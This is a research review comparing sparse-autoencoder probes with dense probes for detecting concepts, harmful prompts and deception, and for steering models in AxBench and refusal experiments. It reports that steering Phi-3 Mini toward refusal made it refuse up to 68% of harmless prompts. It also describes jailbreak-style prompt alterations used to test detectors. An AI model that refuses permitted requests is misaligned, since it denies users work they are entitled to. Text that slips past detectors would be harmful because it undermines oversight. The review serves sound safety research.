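Smith and colleagues found an accidental difference between their harmless and harmful prompts while preparing to train detectors of harmful intent. The harmless prompts came from the Alpaca dataset and the harmful ones from HarmBench. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that some of the harmless ones were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A detector could have scored well by treating every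 question as harmless. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these before training the detectors they compared.

The researchers aren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the SAE, except by reading the prompts. An ordinary probe's high accuracy would not have revealed it, since a probe that has learned to detect question marks is also accurate on other prompts from the same two collections.

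Dataset labels can also be wrong. In their study comparing SAE-based detectors with ordinary probes, Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, a well-known dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent in Gemma 2 9B, which seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers checked sentences that activated this latent but were labelled grammatical, and found that many were ungrammatical.

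To estimate how common such errors were, they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. CoLA's creators had earlier asked native speakers to check the labels and found 13% disagreement, so the models' verdicts probably contain errors too.

The researchers then used the majority verdicts as the correct answers for other sentences. Overall, the latent was about as accurate as a logistic regression probe trained on the original labels. However, it did far better on the sentences that the dataset had apparently mislabelled, probably because the probe had learned from the incorrect labels, whereas the SAE had been trained without any labels. Since their overall accuracy was similar, the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. It was therefore useful for checking the dataset's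 labels, but it was not a better grammar detector.

The latent comes from a language model, and language models also supplied the answers treated as correct. If such models make the same errors about which sentences are grammatical, the test would count those errors as faults in the dataset.

### Finding the same faults with an ordinary probe

Kantamneni and colleagues first found the CoLA errors with the SAE, then discovered that they could also have found them with their logistic regression probe. When the probe marked a sentence as ungrammatical and the dataset marked it as grammatical, the probe was usually right. Although some of its training labels were wrong, the probe had learned enough about grammar from the rest to expose many of the errors.

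The researchers had the same experience with a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts happened to be more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Its highest scores were also on punctuation marks, so this method would have led them to the same fault.

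The SAE was still much more convenient, according to the follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, because its latents already had labels and example texts on Neuronpedia. The researchers could look these up instead of running a probe over millions of tokens. However, the labels need checking. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone who trusted that label would have suspected a fault that did not exist.

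The post also argues that a probe can hide all but the most influential accidental pattern in a dataset. Suppose a probe adds 5 points to a text's score for a final full stop and 2 points for formal wording. The highest-scoring passages will nearly all end in full stops, and a reader may not notice that many are also formal. An SAE can list the two properties as separate latents. A researcher using a probe could correct the punctuation, train a new probe and look again, but would have to repeat this for every fault.

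Smith and colleagues suggest that someone who plans to train a detector on a large model could first inspect the examples with Gemma 2 and its ready-made SAEs, instead of training a new SAE. But a probe trained on Gemma 2's activations could reveal the same faults in the data.

The case for an SAE is stronger when the data has no labels, because a probe needs two labelled groups of examples. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 of the prompts and answers used to fine-tune Tulu-3, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for pairs of latents, one active on the prompt and one on the answer, that occurred together unusually often. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts were paired with latents for hope in the answers. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which appeared in many answers to maths problems because of a formatting instruction given to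 the model that wrote them. A language model asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one.

Jiang and colleagues then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to add the sentence. It was most likely to do so when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and it sometimes did so for programming questions. Counting repeated phrases would probably also have found the sentence, since its wording never changes, but would not have shown which kinds of prompt triggered it.

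## Detecting and steering a known concept with a constructed dataset

An SAE is most useful for checking data that nobody has labelled. If the concept already has a name, a language model can write a hundred or more labelled examples for about a cent. Researchers can fit a probe to those examples, or compute a steering direction from them, and compare the result with the best SAE latent. Latents chosen with the same examples detect a concept almost as well as the simple methods, but seldom better. In steering, SAEs at first did much worse than prompts, and better ways of choosing latents have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

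### Making the examples and fitting a probe

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detection and steering on 500 concepts at a time, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. For the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered ordinary instructions while working the concept into each answer. For the negative examples, the Gemma model under study answered other instructions normally. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples, and generating an example cost less than $0.00006. Using the same negatives for every concept reduced the total cost further.

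A detector can do well on such data by recognising a single word, so the test data also contained hard negatives. The researchers looked for words related to the concept that also have an unrelated meaning, and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that used the unrelated meaning. If the concept were riverbanks, for example, a text about a bank that lends money would be a hard negative.

Positive and negative examples should be alike in everything except the concept. Smith and colleagues had to remove question marks and brackets from their prompts for this reason. AxBench only partly meets this requirement, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A detector could therefore learn to tell the two models' writing apart instead of detecting the concept, though this would fail on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote.

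Logistic regression turns a probe's score, w·x + c, into a probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

The loss is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. If w·x + c is 2, then p is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if the example is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. Training adjusts w and c to lower the average loss, whereas a mean-difference direction is computed without any fitting. With thousands of weights and 144 examples, many choices of w separate the training data perfectly, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. They set its strength by trying several values on held-out validation examples, then measure the AUROC on a separate test set.

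### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues presented the broadest comparison of detectors at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They built 113 yes-or-no tasks from existing labelled datasets instead of writing new ones. The tasks included identifying whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether one sentence followed logically from another, which sport an athlete played and which emotion a tweet expressed. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best on average.

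They fitted k-sparse probes to three SAEs, which had about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Each probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples.

The researchers tested five other classifiers directly on the activations, trying ten settings for each. Two used logistic regression, one on the full activations and the other on only the few directions along which the examples varied most. The third, a nearest-neighbour classifier, gave each text the label of the training examples most similar to it. The fourth, XGBoost, combined many small decision trees, and the fifth was a small neural network.

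A fair comparison has to choose between methods without using the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who trains every available method and keeps the one with the highest validation score. They did this once with the five ordinary classifiers and once with the SAE probes added, then compared the test scores of the two winners. If logistic regression scored 0.91 on validation and 0.90 on test, while an SAE probe scored 0.92 and 0.88, the practitioner would switch to the SAE probe and the test score would fall by 0.02.

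With up to 1,024 training examples per task and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit here, because a dense probe has enough data to find a good direction without an SAE. They thought SAEs might help in harder conditions, where starting from a few meaningful latents could keep a probe from learning coincidental patterns in the data.

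They created three such conditions. For scarce data, they reduced the training set in steps, down to two examples. For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. For label noise, they flipped up to half the training labels. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of scarcity or imbalance. Noisy labels also corrupt the validation scores, so for that condition the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. The SAE probe did worse both with noisy labels and on shifted data.

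The results for the smallest training sets need careful interpretation because most methods reached perfect validation scores with only a few examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. Including several SAE probes also made the procedure more likely to pick one that had done well by luck. But this doesn't explain the overall result, because the best SAE probe also did worse on average than the best ordinary classifier when the two were compared directly.

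The main results held in Llama 3.1 8B, except on a few tasks where the SAE did clearly better. The researchers also used a smaller Gemma model to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

SAE probes improved when they used more latents, and when the SAE itself had more latents active at once. Both changes make the probe more like a dense one. They also make it harder to inspect, since a person can read 16 labels more easily than 128.

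### Early wins that disappeared

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that several early results favoured SAEs, and that the team was excited that SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets. But the team had compared the highest test scores of each kind of method, and a practitioner can't choose a method by its test score. When they chose by validation score, they could no longer reliably tell which datasets the SAE would do better on.

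A reader of the post objected to using one layer for every task. Suppose layer 12 represents a concept with a single direction, while layer 20 contains only many weak traces of it. A dense probe at layer 20 can combine those traces, but a probe limited to 16 latents can't, even if the SAE is perfect. The reader thought a fair test would try each method at several layers. Someone who replied agreed in principle but expected this to make little difference. Any probe with few inputs will also struggle, at any layer, to capture concepts made up of many smaller ones.

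Another early result in favour of SAEs came from combining information across a whole text. An Anthropic team had already reported a slight advantage for SAEs from doing this. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained detectors to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained the detectors on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They described the work as preliminary.

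The last token may carry little information about a harmful phrase in the middle of a prompt, so Bricken and colleagues took the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the text. With this change, detectors built on latents matched or slightly beat those built on activations on the synthetic data. The advantage disappeared on the human-written prompts, where the last token worked better than the maximum in a small 18-layer model, and activations slightly outperformed latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that taking the maximum may cause overfitting, because it gives the detector about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt.

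The results depended a good deal on the training data. They improved when the SAE's training data contained extra biology text, except on the human-written prompts. If the model's training data had chat tags, which mark whether the user or the assistant is speaking, the texts used to train the SAE and the detector needed them too.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a detector only on the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as detectors that used latents or whole activations. This makes the advantage harder to interpret, because information about harmful prompts was evidently present in both the reconstructed and unreconstructed parts. One possible reason is shrinkage, which leaves a remnant of every active latent's direction in the unreconstructed part.

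Kantamneni and colleagues thought the SAE's slight lead came from a weak comparison. Bricken and colleagues had taken the maximum of each activation dimension over the text, as they had for each latent. This makes sense for latents, which are meant to stand for separate concepts, but a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own. Suppose a concept has the direction (0.8, 0.6), and two tokens have the activations (4, 0) and (0, 3). Along that direction, the tokens score 3.2 and 1.8. Taking the maximum of each dimension gives (4, 3), which scores 5, so the text seems to contain the concept more strongly than any of its tokens does.

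As a stronger alternative, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention probe, which learns where in the text to look. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), where aₜ = e^(xₜ·q) / Σₛ e^(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest where xₜ·q is high. For example, suppose a text has three tokens for which xₜ·q is 0, 3 and 0, and xₜ·v is 1, 4 and −1. The weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the score is about 3.6. A probe that used v on the last token alone would give −1 and miss the concept.

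The researchers tested this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes using only the last token had beaten ordinary last-token probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the text raised that share to 19.6%, but adding the attention probe to the ordinary methods lowered it to 8.7%. On a hate speech dataset, for instance, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.722, the best SAE probe 0.788 and the attention probe 0.812. SAE probes still did better on some datasets, such as medical texts about digestive diseases, where the best SAE probe reached 0.686 and the best ordinary one 0.677.

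Kantamneni and colleagues mention the same weakness in a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which found that SAE probes did better on safety-related datasets. The study combined latents across the text but compared them only with probes that read a single token. It also reduced each latent to on or off, which made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

### Detection in AxBench

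In AxBench, SAE latents detected concepts less accurately than two simple supervised methods, even though every concept began as the label of an actual latent, which would seem to favour SAEs. Wu and colleagues first used that latent as the detector, and its average AUROC was 0.695 across two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A mean-difference direction from the 144 training examples reached 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940.

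The SAE did worse mostly because of its latents' labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and used the training examples to find the latent with the highest AUROC, its average test score was 0.917. An SAE therefore usually has a latent that detects the concept fairly well, but it is often not the one whose label names the concept. Finding that latent required labelled examples, and the same examples were enough to build a better detector without an SAE.

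A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, almost the same as the best latent. Wu and colleagues note that text written by language models has statistical quirks that word counts can pick up. They also say that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss concepts that are more abstract. AxBench is therefore weaker evidence about detecting concepts such as deception, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

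Any given concept is rare in real text, so the researchers also added 3,600 negatives to each test set, which left about 1% of the texts positive. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method finds most of the positives and raises few false alarms. The ranking of the methods changed little. The SAE still did poorly, although its latents are usually inactive and so might have been expected to raise few false alarms.

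### Steering in AxBench

For steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried to make each answer include the concept. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

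Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so an answer that repeats "bridge" a hundred times scores zero even though it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering direction, chose the best one on half the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

AxBench compared steering directions with prompting and fine-tuning. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt that told Gemma to include the concept. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses little compute, trains small additions to a model's weights. LoReFT trains small edits to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, a new method introduced in the paper, learns one direction from the labelled examples and trains it for detection and steering together.

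| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

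Prompting did best, by a wide margin over every steering direction except ReFT-r1. Its lead was greater in the larger Gemma model, where it scored about 1.07 and the next-best method stayed below 0.78. In the smaller model, LoReFT matched it and ReFT-r1 came close at the earlier of the two layers. Larger models may be better at following a prompt, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

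The mean-difference direction steered better than the SAE in between 52% and 64% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, which is a modest lead. The SAE steered better than the linear probe, although the probe was one of the best detectors. Choosing latents by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering.

A good detector can steer badly because its weights also have to cancel out unrelated activity. Suppose a concept with strength s adds s(1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated feature with strength n adds n(1, 1). The activation is then (s + n, n), and the weights (1, −1) recover s exactly. But (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so steering along it adds two units of the concept and subtracts one unit of the unrelated feature, which may damage the answer.

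Wu and colleagues thought that better labels might improve the SAE's results.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

A latent's usual label describes the text that activates it, but steering depends on what the latent makes the model write. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the latents that activate on a concept are often different from those that make the model write about it. For example, one latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though continuing text that ended in "primary". A latent in a late layer promoted words for hair, although none of them were among the words that activated it. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a messy-haired girl in a crowd.

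To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues defined an output score. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours. They then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthen the latent considerably. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one the model now ranks highest as its next token and compute

output score ≈ (1 − r/V) × p

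where r is that token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. (The full definition subtracts the same quantity without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral opening.) If the token is near the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. The "hair" latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. The method takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. High output scores were mostly found in the last third of the layers.

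Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
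| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Choosing latents by output score closes 32% of the gap between Arad and colleagues' own unselected results and prompting at layer 20, but only 12% at layer 31. The improvement is larger when measured from the original AxBench scores, closing about 40% of the gap at layer 20 and 35% at layer 31, but part of it was there before any selection and must come from other differences in how the two teams steered. With selection, the SAE came fairly close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

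The comparison is also uneven, because discarding a latent discards its concept. The other methods had to steer towards every concept in the benchmark, while the selected SAE score covers only those whose latents passed the test. In the team's separate sample of latents from every layer, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent failed the test needs another method.

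*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this loss by measuring steering scores at every share of concepts kept. Its method, DAFI, describes both the inputs that activate a latent and the outputs it promotes, and a language model uses these descriptions to judge whether the latent is fit for steering. On 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI did 30.5% better than selection by output score and 23.2% better than no selection. Selection by output score therefore did slightly worse there than keeping every latent, so its benefit may depend on the model and layer. The score without selection was 0.140, and DAFI's 23% improvement still leaves it far below the 0.731 that Wu and colleagues reported for prompting at that layer.

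### Using labelled data to choose the latent

Labelled data can also help when steering with an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the usual automatic labels with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which covered subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They measured how often each latent was active in a post and matched the latent to the tag that this activity predicted best. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches for each site.

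Latents chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well on the AxBench scale as LoRA had in the original benchmark, at least for several of the sites. Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is a simpler instruction than many of Neuronpedia's labels. Steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for whether an answer contained the concept, so the remaining difference is mostly in fluency and instruction following. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

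With this result, SAEs can score as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, though both still rank below prompting. But the 50 best matches are concepts the SAE is known to represent well, while the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts, which are different and probably harder. Nobody has shown that an SAE can match LoRA on a list of concepts fixed beforehand. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

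### What steering refusal costs

AxBench rates the steered answer but doesn't test whether steering makes the model worse at other things. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues measured this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often.

The researchers needed very little data to find a latent that increased refusals. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents were active while it refused. Fewer than a hundred were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped each of these candidates to a high value, tested them on 250 prompts and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently. They then ran full tests, clamping it to 10 and to 12.

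They also tested a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering, and attention steering, which makes some attention heads focus on that prompt. MMLU tests knowledge in many subjects with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a collection that includes prompts designed to trick the model.

| | No steering | System prompt | Attention steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
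|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 56.4% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the lower value, the model refused far more harmful prompts, but it also refused four in ten harmless ones and lost more than ten points on each test of ability. At 12, its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model never refused a test question, so excessive caution doesn't explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the latents behind refusal are more entangled with general abilities than people had assumed.

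The system prompt hardly affected scores on the tests of ability, but it stopped fewer harmful prompts from WildGuard. It did slightly better than the latent in a separate test of attacks spread over several messages, which succeeded 55.9% of the time against the unsteered model, 32.6% with the latent at 12 and 29.4% with the system prompt.

This damage may not be specific to SAEs. Attention steering produced almost the same number of refusals as steering with the latent at 10, with slightly larger losses on both tests and more harmless prompts refused. O'Brien and colleagues did not try a mean-difference direction, which would have shown more directly whether the damage was particular to the latent or would follow from any steering strong enough to cause refusals. They cite Lee and colleagues' proposal to steer only under certain conditions, which would leave most harmless prompts unaffected.

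### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The best-known success for SAEs on a targeted task comes from a 2024 post for Tilde Research, in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from using regular expressions in its code, with few labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues report that switching off SAE latents did this better than the alternatives. Wu and colleagues report that no alternative offered a better trade-off between controlling the output and preserving the model's other abilities.

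The task suits an SAE unusually well, partly because the concept is simple. Setting a latent for regular expressions to zero also changes the model only where the latent would have been active, whereas the refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini was held at a high value on prompts unrelated to refusal. Suppressing a concept also doesn't require the latent to produce fluent text about it, which was the difficulty in AxBench.

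The shortage of labelled examples is a less convincing explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs had no average advantage in detection even with very small training sets, though detecting a concept is a different task from suppressing it. They also caution that the few studies reporting such successes each examine a single case and did not always compare SAEs with equally strong alternatives.

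## Testing detectors on data unlike their training data

In practice, a detector may be used on texts that come from a different source than its training data, are in another language or disguise what they ask for. Most of the results in the previous section come from new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show how well detectors handle such changes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought SAEs might do better than dense probes on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differs systematically from the training data. The team found the opposite in its own experiment, and other tests have mostly been mixed or unfavourable to SAEs. A few reports favour SAEs, including one from a company that develops SAE-based tools.

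Smith and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind experiment, divide what a detector can learn into noise, accidental cues and genuine signs of a concept. Noise is specific to the training examples, so a detector that learns it makes mistakes even on new examples from the same source. An accidental cue, such as prompt length, correlates with the concept throughout that source and misleads the detector only on out-of-distribution data. The researchers had hoped that a probe limited to a few latents would rely mostly on genuine signs.

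Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for danger and one for length. In the training data, every harmful prompt is dangerous and long, with the activation (1, 1), and every harmless one is neither, with the activation (0, 0). A dense probe that adds the two numbers gives scores of 2 and 0, separating the prompts perfectly. In the new data, the harmful prompts are short, (1, 0), and the harmless ones are long, (0, 1). The dense probe now gives every prompt a score of 1 and cannot tell them apart, while a sparse probe that uses only a danger latent gets every prompt right. The sparse probe does better only if it uses the danger latent, because a length latent would fit the training data equally well but get every new prompt wrong.

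### Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful prompts

Smith's team labelled a prompt as harmful based on what the user wanted, even if a trick in the wording made the model comply, so a detector couldn't succeed just by predicting refusals. The training prompts came from HarmBench and Alpaca, after the team removed the question marks and other accidental differences it found between the two. The out-of-distribution prompts came from AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), an internal collection of chat data, and a benchmark of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

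The researchers also altered prompts to make their wording misleading. They made some harmful requests look less harmful by adding text designed to get past a model's refusals. They put other alarming text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. The training set and the OOD set contained different alterations of both kinds. When an alteration had weaker and stronger versions, the researchers used the weaker ones for training to make the OOD test harder. The final sets had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

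All the detectors read layer 20 of the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT, because probes worked most reliably there. Taking the highest value across the whole prompt generally gave the best results, but reading only the marker that closes the user's turn was almost as good. The researchers suspect that the model gathers information about harm at that marker, which might explain why taking the maximum helped them less than it had helped Bricken and colleagues with prompts about biological weapons.

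The team also worried that the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model might have missed concepts specific to chat, because they had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model. The researchers therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and, separately, fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both methods improved detection by about the same amount, and the team used fine-tuning for the main results because it was quicker. Neither adding prompts from the detection task to the fine-tuning data nor resetting some latents to free them for new concepts made a significant difference.

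The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. No single latent came near this on the training data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap, and on OOD data the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe.

Groups of latents did better. The researchers tried k-sparse probes with between 2 and 50 latents, and most of the gap to the dense probe closed once k reached 5. They report needing about 20 latents to fit the training data. These probes were nearly perfect on new examples from the same sources but distinctly worse on out-of-distribution data, where the dense probe's performance barely dropped. Choosing the latents whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts gave about the same results as selecting them with an L1-penalised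 regression.

### Probing the reconstruction

A k-sparse probe can do badly because the SAE lost information or because the probe uses too few latents. To tell which, the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This probe could use every dimension, so if it did worse than a probe on the original activation, the SAE had to be the cause.

| | Training examples | New examples, same sources | OOD examples |
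|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the activation (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss with the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the OOD score falls to about 0.951. This means the probe on the reconstruction scores a random harmless OOD prompt above a random harmful one about 49 times in 1,000, compared with about once in 1,000 for the probe on the activation. On examples from the familiar sources, the score falls by less than 0.003, so a developer who tested only on those would conclude that the SAE had kept nearly everything the detector needed.

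### Cleaned data and a near-perfect dense probe

Both kinds of probe were trained on data that the researchers had cleaned with the SAE's help, so the dense probe had already benefited from the SAE. Without the cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned some of the cues that the cleaning removed and done worse on out-of-distribution data. Sparse probes were expected to have an advantage because they would ignore such cues, so removing the cues reduced that potential advantage.

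Sparse probes would not necessarily have won on the original data. The question-mark latent was one of the best at separating the two groups, so a probe that chose its latents automatically would probably have included it. A person had to look at the latent and recognise that it had nothing to do with harm.

The dense probe also left almost no room for improvement, since it scored 0.999 and a rival could beat it by at most 0.001. The researchers predicted that sparse probes would avoid some of its mistakes on new data, but it made hardly any. The experiment could therefore reveal a disadvantage of sparse probes much more easily than an advantage. The result is still clear for someone who needs a detector of harmful prompts, because a linear probe takes little compute and was almost perfect. The dense probe's performance surprised Smith's team, as the task had seemed complex.

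### The dispute over what the experiment tested

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, described the experiment as evidence about two ambitious hopes for SAEs: that latents would represent concepts crisply, and that together they would break an activation down completely into interpretable concepts. If both were true, he thought, sparse probes should have done better on out-of-distribution data. Marks disagreed. He thought the experiment tested sparse classifiers in general, and that even a perfect SAE might not have helped them much. He had already found the arguments that such classifiers transfer better fairly weak, but he was glad that someone had tested the idea.

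Nanda replied that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, then SAEs should be useful for tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to the dense probe. He took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

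Marks's objection applies to probes limited to a few latents, but not to the probe on the reconstruction, which had no such limit and still lost 0.048. That loss is evidence about the SAEs themselves and supports Nanda's view of the ones available at the time. It doesn't contradict Marks's claim about a perfect SAE, which would reconstruct the activation exactly, so a dense probe on the reconstruction would lose nothing. Nanda's point about a large gap is stronger for single latents than for groups of five or more, which performed much closer to the dense probe.

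Marks preferred a test in which a person chooses the latents. Another team had already tried a similar test in which a language model chose them.

### Eight shifted datasets

For eight of their 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the usual data and tested them on 300 altered examples per task. They changed the language of the text in three tasks that required the probe to recognise a phrase, such as "living room", in a sentence. In three others about historical figures, such as whether a person was a politician, they altered how the names were written or replaced the people with cartoon characters. For the last two, on grammar and logical entailment, they used existing datasets designed as extreme versions of the original tasks.

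Validation scores didn't indicate how well a probe would do on the altered data, so the researchers compared logistic regression with one SAE probe. The SAE had 131,000 latents, of which about 114 were active at a time. Logistic regression did better overall on the altered data. These tests cover a wider range of changes than DeepMind's, but with only eight tasks and one SAE, they can't establish how often SAE probes transfer worse.

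The researchers tried to improve three of the SAE probes that had transferred badly. They limited each probe to the eight latents that best separated its training examples and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each latent. They then asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the descriptions by relevance to the task, and to rank a latent lower if it seemed likely to mislead the probe on the altered data. This let them drop the least relevant latents one by one.

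Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task. Both gains were small compared with what the probes had lost on the altered data. The same cut failed for politicians, where the probe seemed to need all eight latents. The latent for living rooms, which o1 ranked first, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones.

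The descriptions were also an imperfect guide to which latents would transfer. For the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but it scored 0.65 on the French sentences, slightly more than the latent for living rooms. With 300 examples, such a small difference may be due to chance, but an unrelated latent should have scored close to 0.5. The researchers suggest that its description was inaccurate or that the French examples contained an accidental cue of their own. A person might judge latents better than o1 did, but o1 had information about how the data would change, which developers often lack.

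Smith and colleagues report that dense probes also detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes in a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

Translation changes the words but not the concept, so a harder test is to detect a concept that takes a different form in each kind of text, such as whether a question can be answered. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of answerability on one kind of question and tested them on others. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and its ready-made SAEs for layers 20 and 31, with 131,000 latents each.

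| Test data | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, also used for training | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | 484 | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes-or-no question comes with the passage from a similar question |
| Equations | 2,000 | One of the variables has no value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks the age of a person with an invented name |

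The researchers used 2,000 SQuAD questions to find the individual latents that best predicted answerability at the last token. They fitted a scale and an offset for each of the best latents and tested the resulting detectors on the other data. In the main experiments, they read each latent's value before the SAE applied its threshold, because the SAE sets many values to zero at that step, which would hide any differences between them. For comparison, they trained dense probes on ten random selections of SQuAD questions.

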